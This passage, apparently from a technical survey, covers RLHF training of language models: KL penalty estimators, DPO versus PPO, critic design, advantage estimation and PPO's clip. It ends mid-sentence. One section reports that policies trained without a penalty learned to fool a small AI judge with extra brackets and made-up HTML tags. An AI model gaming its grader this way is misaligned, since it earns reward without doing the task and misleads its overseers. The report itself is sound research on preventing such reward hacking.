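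Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, because the constant cancels in $Z$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may be far too strong or too weak with another. The best policy also depends on the reference model, especially when good answers are rare. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model produces a correct answer 1% of the time, the best policy produces one 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. PPO only approximates this policy, and it may never sample a response that the reference model very rarely produces.

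### Estimating the divergence from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from the responses that the policy has just sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed the three estimates that most libraries use, now known as k1, k2 and k3. With $\rho = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, they are

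$$k_1 = \log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} (\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \log \rho + \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The first is the quantity inside the average that defines KL. It is right on average but noisy, and, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes, it can give a negative estimate even though KL is never negative. The extra term in k3, $1/\rho - 1$, averages zero over the policy's samples, so it doesn't change the average of the estimate, and it cancels much of the noise. The table applies all three to the $\beta = 1$ policy from the example, whose true divergence is 0.323.

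| Estimate | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | If C is sampled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.323 | 0.77 |
| k2 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.345 | 0.22 |
| k3 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.323 | 0.26 |

k3 is the obvious choice for a chart that monitors drift. Training also needs the gradient of the divergence, and an estimator that gives a good value can still give a badly wrong gradient.

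### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

Developers can apply the penalty in two ways. PPO-based RLHF traditionally subtracts the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number. GRPO popularised adding the estimate to the loss instead, so that it is differentiated with the rest of the loss.

The two placements are not equivalent, because the weights affect the divergence twice. They determine the log ratio of a given response, and they also determine how often the policy samples that response. For any estimate $k$ that is right on average, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

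$$\nabla \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla k \right] + \mathbb{E}\left[ k\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \right]$$

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first part, and a penalty in the reward supplies only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out how this affects each estimate and found the error in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

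With k1, the first part is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, and putting it in the loss gives no penalty at all, only noise. Differentiating k2 happens to give the correct gradient, even though its value is slightly off. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. (Most papers call this the forward KL and the intended one the reverse KL, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the swapped version.)

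The next table shows the average push that each version gives to the three responses, again for the $\beta = 1$ policy. A is rarer under this policy than under the reference model and C is more common, so a working penalty should raise A and lower C. The last column gives results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with four of these versions.

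| Penalty | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | +0.24 | +0.10 | −0.34 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| k2 in the loss (correct) | +0.24 | +0.10 | −0.34 | not tested |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 | full or partial collapse |
| k3 in the loss | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.33 | stable |

With k3 in the reward, the policy collapses because the estimate is large for A once A has become rare, and subtracting it from A's reward makes A even rarer.

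Using k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, pulls the policy back toward the reference model but changes the optimal policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal probabilities of the three responses become 0.12, 0.13 and 0.75 instead of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, so the worst response appears three times as often as intended. Shah and colleagues got better results with k1 in the reward. For Qwen2.5-7B with $\beta = 0.05$, the relative improvement in scores was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the larger improvement was on mathematics, at 16%.

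The choice matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model, because the two divergences are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with $\beta = 0.001$, and the correct gradient and the k3 loss gave about the same reward for the same drift. When they trained the model to imitate a very different one with 70 billion parameters, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but the k3 loss made little progress.

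The k3 estimate has another weakness if developers compute it for a whole response at once. If the reference model gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 10% higher than the policy does, $1/\rho$ is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sharp gradient spikes with k3 and steady training with k2 when the estimates are computed for whole responses.

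Several fixes keep the convenience of a loss term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. That gradient is correct only for responses sampled from the current weights, though its error on older responses is generally smaller than that of k1 or k3. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) also reduces the noise. At each position, it computes the divergence exactly over a few likely tokens, such as 32, and samples one more token to estimate the rest. This avoids storing probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of 130,000 to 260,000.

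It is less clear whether the penalty should account for a token's effect on later ones. The correct gradient for a whole response penalizes each token for all the drift from that token onward, while a per-token loss penalizes it only for its own. Tang and Munos reduced the divergence faster with the whole-response gradient. Zhang and Ba prefer the per-token version for long reasoning. Their main evidence is that WARP, a method with a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6% on questions that required a search engine, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. That compares two complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Response length may explain some of the disagreement, since a sum over thousands of later tokens is very noisy, and Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main comparison.

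### Runs without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out. A verifier is equally accurate however far the policy has drifted, so the original reason for the penalty mostly disappears. The penalty also slows learning and requires running a second model over every response. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

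Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward. The figures for the reward model are win rates against reference answers, and those for the other two rewards are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Source of reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
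| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty was useless or harmful with the rule-based check but helped with the other two rewards. The judge was a small model, and although it was given the correct answer, policies trained without the penalty learned to fool it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The last column shows Ackermann and colleagues' alternative, which penalises large gradients instead of drift. They argue that when a policy exploits a flaw in the reward, a small change to its weights would often lose that reward, and that keeping gradients small steers training toward policies whose reward is less sensitive to such changes. This method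 did best in all six rows, but it could still fail if the reward is wrong over a broad region of possible weights.

Training sometimes needs the penalty even with a verifier. Zhang and Ba needed a small one to prevent collapse when they updated all of a model's weights. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty with $\beta$ of only 0.005 stabilized runs trained on responses from older weights. PPO's clip can't replace the penalty because it limits a single update, not the total drift.

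### References that move

A penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model restrains a policy that has improved a great deal as much as one that has gone wrong. One remedy is to periodically reset the reference to the current policy. In theory, each reset multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same solution as one round at $\beta = 0.5$. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues could not match the results of resets by lowering $\beta$. On summaries of Reddit posts, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to the long stretch of training before each reset, during which the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's answers. But resets made almost no difference to one of the four models, and on general instructions the 3-billion-parameter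 policy did better with a fixed reference.

Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually. Theirs is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{ema}} + (1 - \eta)\, \theta$$

With the recommended $\eta = 0.99$, applied every ten steps, the reference moves 1% of the way toward the policy each time. If the reward keeps pushing the policy in one direction, the gap between policy and reference settles at a constant size while both continue to move. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes instead of how far it can go, so it no longer guards against slow drift into answers that the reward model misjudges.

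The penalty can also be too strong for the step size. Zhang and Ba show that the gap stays bounded only if $\alpha \beta \lambda_{\max} < 1 + \eta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the policy's probabilities change along the most sensitive direction in the weights. When the product is between $\eta$ and $1 + \eta$, the policy overshoots and swings back. Above that range, the swings grow.

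On seven sets of questions that required a search engine, the moving reference raised GRPO's average from 31.2% to 34.8%. Adding the more precise KL estimate raised it to about 42%, so most of the improvement came from the estimate. The best plain version used the swapped divergence and averaged 42.3%, compared with 36.4% for the intended divergence. The intended divergence caught up only with an extra term that spread out the policy's choices. This complicates Shah and colleagues' advice to follow the intended gradient, because a precise gradient of the "wrong" divergence can evidently work very well. On six mathematics benchmarks, the full method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 50.3% to 52.8%.

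### Direct preference optimization

The exact solution also makes it possible to skip reinforcement learning. Solved for the reward, as above, it shows that a policy and its reference model together imply a reward for every response: $\hat r(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, plus the term $\beta \log Z$. That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) put this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's score. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the loss is

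$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r) \big)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 1. The implied rewards differ by 0.3, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the chosen response is 57%, and the loss is 0.55. Both responses come from the dataset, so direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't sample any responses during training. It needs only the policy and the reference model, whereas PPO uses four networks by Lambert's count.

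The saving has a drawback, because the loss constrains only the responses in the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three answers, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only comparison prefers the first answer to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises it. This policy produces the preferred answer less often than the reference model does, and it mostly produces an answer that no one judged and the reference model would never write. The KL-regularised objective rules this out, because its optimal policy multiplies the third answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which leaves it at zero.

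### DPO compared with PPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. Two studies from 2024 tested this more widely, and both favoured PPO. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to general requests, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. The gap was far wider on competitive programming, where a supervised 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO reduced it to zero. An iterative version of DPO, trained on newly sampled and labelled programs, reached 3.2%.

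PPO needed careful tuning to beat DPO. With a batch of 64, PPO cut the success rate on another set of introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch and using a moving average as the reference raised the rate to 44.4%. DPO also improved when its training data was closer to the policy's own outputs. In a safety test, extra supervised training on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's share of safe responses from 55% to 72%, and repeated rounds of sampling and labelling raised it to 99.9%, though the answers remained less helpful than PPO's.

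Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, and PPO's average over a broad set of benchmarks was 0.7 points higher. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

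More recent results also favour methods that sample from the policy, though the margin varies greatly. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation tests, GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty beat DPO for all four models, by 0.5 to 16 percentage points of win rate. The judge was a larger reward model that had also labelled the training comparisons, so these figures show how well each method's outputs matched that model's preferences, not people's.

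## Training a critic to judge each token

Methods that sample from the policy have to determine which tokens of a response contributed to its score. PPO uses a critic to predict the score after each token, and reinforces tokens after which the predicted score rises. The critic doesn't generate text, and developers discard it when training ends.

Developers usually make the critic from a copy of the supervised model or the reward model. Like a reward model, the critic outputs a single number, but it does so at every token instead of once at the end. Its target is the *value* of the partial response, which is the average final reward over all the ways the policy might finish it:

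$$V^\pi(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ R(x,y) \mid x, y_{<t} \right]$$

If a correct solution earns 1 and the policy would finish a half-written solution correctly in seven attempts out of ten, the value of that half-written solution is 0.7. The value depends on the policy as well as the text, so the critic has to keep learning as the policy changes.

### From predictions to advantages

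Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ the reward that arrives with that token. The one-step error, also called the temporal-difference error, is the change in outlook that the token brought:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the next value counts as zero. Without a KL penalty in the reward, $r_t$ is zero everywhere except at the last token, where it is the score of the whole response. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually leaves that out.)

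Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from token $t$ onward and shrinks each later one by another factor of $\lambda$, a setting between 0 and 1:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a response has three tokens, the critic's predictions before them are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and the final reward is 1.

| Token | Prediction before it | One-step error | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ |
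|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first token's advantage is $0.1 + 0.5 \times (-0.3) + 0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.125$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ makes the second token less likely because the critic's prediction dropped after it, but $\lambda = 1$ makes it more likely because the response still succeeded.

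Collecting the terms shows what GAE compares. When the only reward comes at the end,

$$A_t = \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\left( V_{t+1} + \lambda V_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t-1} V_T \right)}_{\text{later predictions}} + \underbrace{\lambda^{T-t} R}_{\text{actual reward}} - V_t$$

The first two parts form a weighted average, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it comes from the critic's later predictions. Using these predictions in place of the observed reward is called bootstrapping.

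### Noise against bias

With $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - V_t$. Because $V_t$ depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, it is an ordinary baseline. The average update is therefore correct even with a terrible critic, although individual updates may be very noisy. With a smaller $\lambda$, the advantage includes predictions made after the policy picked the token, and errors in those predictions make the average update wrong.

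Suppose half of all responses succeed whether or not the policy writes "clearly", but the critic raises its prediction from 0.5 to 0.7 after that word. With $\lambda = 0$, the word gets an advantage of 0.2 every time, and averaging over more samples doesn't remove the error. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets 0.5 when the response succeeds and −0.5 when it fails. The expected advantage is then zero, which is correct, but the average over 100 occurrences will typically be off by 0.05. A perfect critic would remove this trade-off, because bootstrapping from correct values adds no bias.

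### The critic's loss

The critic trains alongside the policy, on the same responses. Its loss is the squared distance between its prediction and a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \left( V_\phi(x, y_{<t}) - \hat V_t \right)^2, \qquad \hat V_t = A_t + V_t$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights, and the target stays fixed during the update. The target can use a different $\lambda$ from the policy's advantages. In the three-token example, $\lambda = 1$ makes the target 1 at every token, while $\lambda = 0$ makes the targets 0.6, 0.3 and 1, the first two of which are the critic's own predictions. If similar partial responses succeed 70% of the time, then with $\lambda = 1$ their targets are 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%. A prediction of 0.7 therefore minimises the average squared error, even though each individual target is too high or too low.

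Many implementations also limit how far a prediction can move in one update. In Lambert's example code, once a prediction has moved toward its target by more than a set amount, such as 0.2, the loss stops pushing it further. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the critic can instead learn to classify responses as successes or failures. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) reports a small improvement from this.

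### Long answers and the choice of lambda

The actual reward's weight in the advantage of token $t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}$, which shrinks exponentially with the token's distance from the end of the response.

| $\lambda$ | 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens before | 10,000 tokens before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
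| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The usual default of $\lambda = 0.95$ comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is noisy. In a 10,000-token solution to a math problem, this value makes the advantages of nearly all tokens depend on the critic alone. If the critic's targets use the same $\lambda$, its predictions for early tokens also depend almost entirely on its own later predictions, and information about the actual result spreads backward very slowly.

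*VAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, therefore ties $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of the response. The weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ sum to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. Making that sum proportional to the length gives

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L \quad \Rightarrow \quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The reward's weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of the response's length. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $\lambda$ is 0.9975 for a 1,000-token response and 0.99975 for a 10,000-token response, and the weight is about 0.08 in both cases. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights for other settings: about 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for 0.5 and 0.51 for 1.5.

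Researchers have not settled whether language models need any bootstrapping. Venkatraman and colleagues compared $\lambda = 1$ with 0.999888, which leaves the reward a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. The smaller value gave clearly higher rewards on a set of reasoning puzzles, though with only two runs per setting. They point out that several earlier studies, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open critic-based project from 2025, compared $\lambda = 1$ with much smaller values, which leave the reward almost no weight at the start of a long response. Such a comparison can make bootstrapping look useless when $\lambda$ was just set too low.

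### Testing the critic's predictions

The main benefit of a critic is that it can tell good tokens from bad ones, and a poor critic loses that benefit even with $\lambda = 1$. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how well critics do this in models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, which they trained on school and competition mathematics. To estimate the true value at a step in a solution, they had the policy finish the solution 256 times from there and took the share of correct answers.

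The 7-billion-parameter model's critic did poorly on competition problems. Its prediction was within 0.05 of the true value for at most 65% of steps, and less often early in training. It sometimes gave a high value to a solution that almost never succeeded. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic was, for most of training, barely better than chance at picking the best one. Its errors grew toward the end of the solution, possibly because the first steps resemble text from earlier training while later ones are more varied.

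A standard check gave no warning of this. *Explained variance* measures how much of the variation in a target the critic's predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat V_t - V_t)}{\text{Var}(\hat V_t)}$$

A value of 1 means the predictions follow the target perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. Kazemnejad and colleagues' critics scored 0.7 to 0.9 against the true values, but a critic can score that high just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of about 0.9 and half about 0.1, and each step in a solution is either good or bad, which raises or lowers the rate by 0.1. The variance between problems is 0.16, and the steps add only 0.01. A critic that predicts 0.9 for every easy problem and 0.1 for every hard one explains 94% of the variation in true values without distinguishing good steps from bad ones.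 Measured against the 0-or-1 rewards, this critic would score 0.64 and a perfect one 0.68.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' own method, VinePPO, drops the critic and estimates values by sampling. The policy samples nine extra continuations from the start of each step, and their average reward is the value at that point. The advantage of a step is the change in value from its start to its end, and all tokens in the step share it. This method has the precision of $\lambda = 0$ without the bias, because the values come from real outcomes. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and two group-based methods on both datasets. Each update took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one, but VinePPO needed fewer updates. It matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one-third for the smaller.

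The responses in these tests were at most 1,024 tokens long. Longer responses have more steps to sample continuations from, and each continuation takes longer to generate, so the compute needed would rise steeply for a model that reasons over tens of thousands of tokens. The tests are strong evidence that ordinary critics were inaccurate, but they don't show whether better training could fix them.

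### Repairing the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, found that ordinary PPO worsened a model that reasons at length. The model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, fell at the start of training. Its answers also became much shorter, although the verifier gave no extra reward for brevity.

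The researchers traced this to starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, a common practice. The reward model learns only to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score. As a critic, it gave predictions that were too low early in the response and rose toward the end. GAE counted each rise as progress and added up the rises from each token onward, so the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages.

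Yuan and colleagues argue that this pushed the policy toward short responses. That step needs more explanation, because an error that is the same for every possible next token cancels out on average. The explanation may be that ending the response replaces a prediction that is too low with the actual reward, so stopping can get a larger advantage than continuing.

VC-PPO makes two changes to PPO. Before reinforcement learning begins, the critic trains on responses from the fixed supervised policy, with the observed rewards as targets, until it converges. During reinforcement learning, the critic's targets keep $\lambda = 1$ while the policy's advantages use $\lambda = 0.95$. The critic therefore learns from real outcomes however long the response is, and the policy still gets the less noisy advantages that bootstrapping provides. VC-PPO scored 49.0 on AIME, compared with 5.6 for ordinary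 PPO, and both changes were necessary for the full gain.

*VAPO* started from these two repairs and added the length-adaptive $\lambda$. Training began from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary PPO scored 5 on AIME 2024, while *VAPO* reached 60.4 within 5,000 updates and did not crash in any of several runs. Its score was about 10 points above that of DAPO, a group-based method. So a method with a critic can outperform a group-based one on long reasoning, but it is harder to say how much of the gain came from the critic, because *VAPO* also used several responses per prompt, extra training on correct solutions and a looser limit on increases in token probability.

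### Best Practice Critic Optimization

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) changed one part of the method at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. A working method should bring the reward on such a small, easy set close to 100%, so a failure suggests a problem with the optimisation rather than the model or the data. The paper also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to check for overfitting.

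With ordinary PPO and $\lambda = 1$, the reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when Qi and colleagues switched to DPPO, which limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again. Since a smaller $\lambda$ lets more of the critic's error into the policy's update, they kept this setting as a stress test for the next fixes.

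The first repair was to bound the predictions. A critic's last layer can output any number, even when the reward is always between 0 and 1, and the predictions had strayed outside that range. Qi and colleagues passed the raw output $z$ through a curve that flattens at both ends. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$V = \frac{\arctan z}{\pi} + 0.5$$

A raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw output of 10 becomes 0.97 instead of a prediction ten times the largest possible reward. With this change, the training reward could approach 100% even with $\lambda = 0.99$. Stretching and shifting the curve adapts it to any other known range. Rewards from verifiers and rubrics have a known range, but those from a reward model fitted to comparisons usually don't. Adding a KL penalty to the reward would also move the total outside the verifier's range.

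Next, Qi and colleagues trained the critic on the observed reward, as VC-PPO does, while the policy kept $\lambda = 0.99$. The reward became steadier and rose faster. The earlier runs had also shown that explained variance is an unreliable measure of the critic when the targets contain the critic's own predictions. It quickly approached 1 while training was still unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own output.

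The third repair removed advantage normalisation, a step in many PPO implementations that subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. As the policy approaches a perfect score, the advantages and the updates should both shrink toward zero. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes the advantages large again, along with any noise they contain. Subtracting the average can also reverse an advantage's sign. If a token's advantage is 0.02 in a batch with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the normalised advantage is −0.6, so the update makes the token less likely even though it did better than expected. Without normalisation, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on AIME was higher.

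This advice conflicts with Xu and colleagues' programming results, where normalising advantages was one of the changes that made PPO work. The two tests differ in many ways, though. Qi and colleagues also found that leaving out normalisation helped only modestly on a larger dataset, where the policy was still far from a perfect score. The case for leaving it out is strongest late in training.

The last change was the length-adaptive $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, the training reward rose fastest, but accuracy on AIME peaked and then declined. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 avoided the decline but made learning slower. The adaptive version with $\alpha = 0.4$ learned faster than $\lambda = 1$ and lost less accuracy than $\lambda = 0.99$.

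### One response against sixteen

Qi and colleagues then compared the full method with Dr. GRPO, a group-based method that subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt from each response's reward. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt, and the methods with a critic sampled one. All methods used the same total number of responses per update and the same DPPO limit. They also compared the full method with a critic-based method that used observed-reward targets and the length-adaptive $\lambda$, but left the critic's predictions unbounded and normalised the advantages.

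| Model and task | Compared with Dr. GRPO | Compared with the older critic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, 40,300 mathematics problems | better | better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | better | better; the older method stopped improving on AIME after 100 updates |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics | about equal | better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, rubric scores from an AI judge | faster, similar in the end | faster, slightly better in the end |

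Bounding the critic's predictions seems to matter beyond the small test, since removing the bound slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME when training on the 40,300-problem dataset. The comparison with Dr. GRPO is harder to interpret because, with the same number of responses, the critic-based method saw 16 times as many different prompts per update, and part of its lead may come from that variety. Matching the number of responses also doesn't account for the memory and computation the critic needs.

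### Giving the critic the answer

The critic is needed only during training, so it can receive information that the policy never gets, such as the reference answer, a worked solution or the judge's rubric. Researchers call this a privileged critic, and the idea comes from robotics and game-playing systems.

It may look like cheating, but a privileged critic doesn't reveal the answer to the policy. With $\lambda = 1$, its prediction is still only a baseline. If $h$ is the text so far and $z$ is the extra information, the baseline adds nothing to the average update as long as $z$ tells us nothing further about which token the policy will pick next:

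$$\mathbb{E}\left[ V(h, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h) \mid h \right] = 0 \quad \text{if } z \text{ and } y_t \text{ are independent given } h$$

A reference answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the policy wrote anything. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, because the policy sampled those responses separately. The rest of the current response and the current response's reward do not meet it. A critic that received this reward could predict it exactly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. With a smaller $\lambda$, errors in a privileged critic bias the update just as errors in an ordinary critic do.

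The extra information makes the critic's task easier. A critic that has the solution to a Sudoku only has to compare it with the half-filled grid, while a critic without it has to work out whether the grid can still be completed, which is most of the puzzle. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this on 4-billion-parameter models with $\lambda = 1$, so that the critic could help only by reducing noise. On Sudoku, an ordinary critic did worse than a group average, and a critic with the solved grid did better than both. On a task about predicting what programs do, they gave the critic three other responses and their rewards instead of the answer, and it again beat both alternatives. The gain on general reasoning puzzles was smaller. The methods with a critic used 1.5 to 2 times as much hardware as the group average.

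Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a baseline, TETHER, for use while the critic is still unreliable. It mixes the average reward of the other responses in the group with the critic's prediction. It starts with the group average alone, then shifts weight to the critic according to how well each predicted the rewards in earlier batches. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks, but worse than the group average on Sudoku.

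A more accurate critic doesn't always produce a better policy. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, a privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token of a response, compared with 53% for an ordinary one, but the trained policies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on held-out problems. The two critics were nearly identical at the start of a response, and the policy has little left to decide by the last token, so the extra accuracy probably came too late to improve the policy. Qi and colleagues got no benefit from giving the critic the rubric. Giving it the reference answer sped up learning in both of their mathematics tests, but also made the policy overfit sooner on the set of 1,460 problems.

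### Checking a critic during training

Explained variance is still worth recording if it is measured against the observed reward. Separate figures for the beginning, middle and end of responses are more informative than one average, and so are figures for responses to the same prompt. A low figure at the first token may be harmless, because if every problem has a true success rate of 50%, even a perfect critic explains none of the variation before the response begins. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so a critic whose predictions are all 0.3 too high can have a perfect score. Comparing the average prediction with the average reward reveals this kind of error.

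Plotting average advantage against token position can reveal the fault that Yuan and colleagues found, especially if responses shorten sharply in the first updates. Critic predictions outside the possible range of rewards are an even simpler sign. If advantages are normalised, growth in their range as the success rate nears 100% suggests that the updates are amplifying noise.

The most direct test is to repeat Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiment on a small scale. Developers can take a few dozen partial responses, have the current policy finish each one many times, and compare the success rates with the critic's predictions. The standard error of each success rate is at most about 0.03 with 256 continuations and about 0.06 with 64. Sampling several next steps from the same point also tests whether the critic can rank them, which explained variance may not show. It is best to repeat the test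 at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the policy's choices more random. Kazemnejad and colleagues' PPO runs diverged at a temperature of 1.0, which they attribute to the critic having to judge more varied text.

If training is unstable, running it with $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic helps to find the cause. Training that is stable at 1 but collapses at 0.99 suggests that the critic's errors are entering the policy through bootstrapping. If training also collapses at 1, as ordinary PPO did in a small test by Qi and colleagues, the limit on each update is a more likely cause.

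## Limiting each update with PPO's clip

Once every token has an advantage, the optimiser can update the policy. The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, so in principle the optimiser should use each batch of responses for one update and then discard it. But generating responses takes much of a run's time, so developers usually split each batch into minibatches and make an update with each. In the largest runs in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a batch holds 16 responses to each of 256 prompts. Each update uses the responses to 32 prompts, so the policy changes eight times before it generates new responses. PPO's clip is meant to stop these updates from moving the policy too far from the one that generated the batch.

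### The probability ratio

From the second update on, the responses come from a slightly older policy than the one in training. The probability ratio corrects for this. It divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

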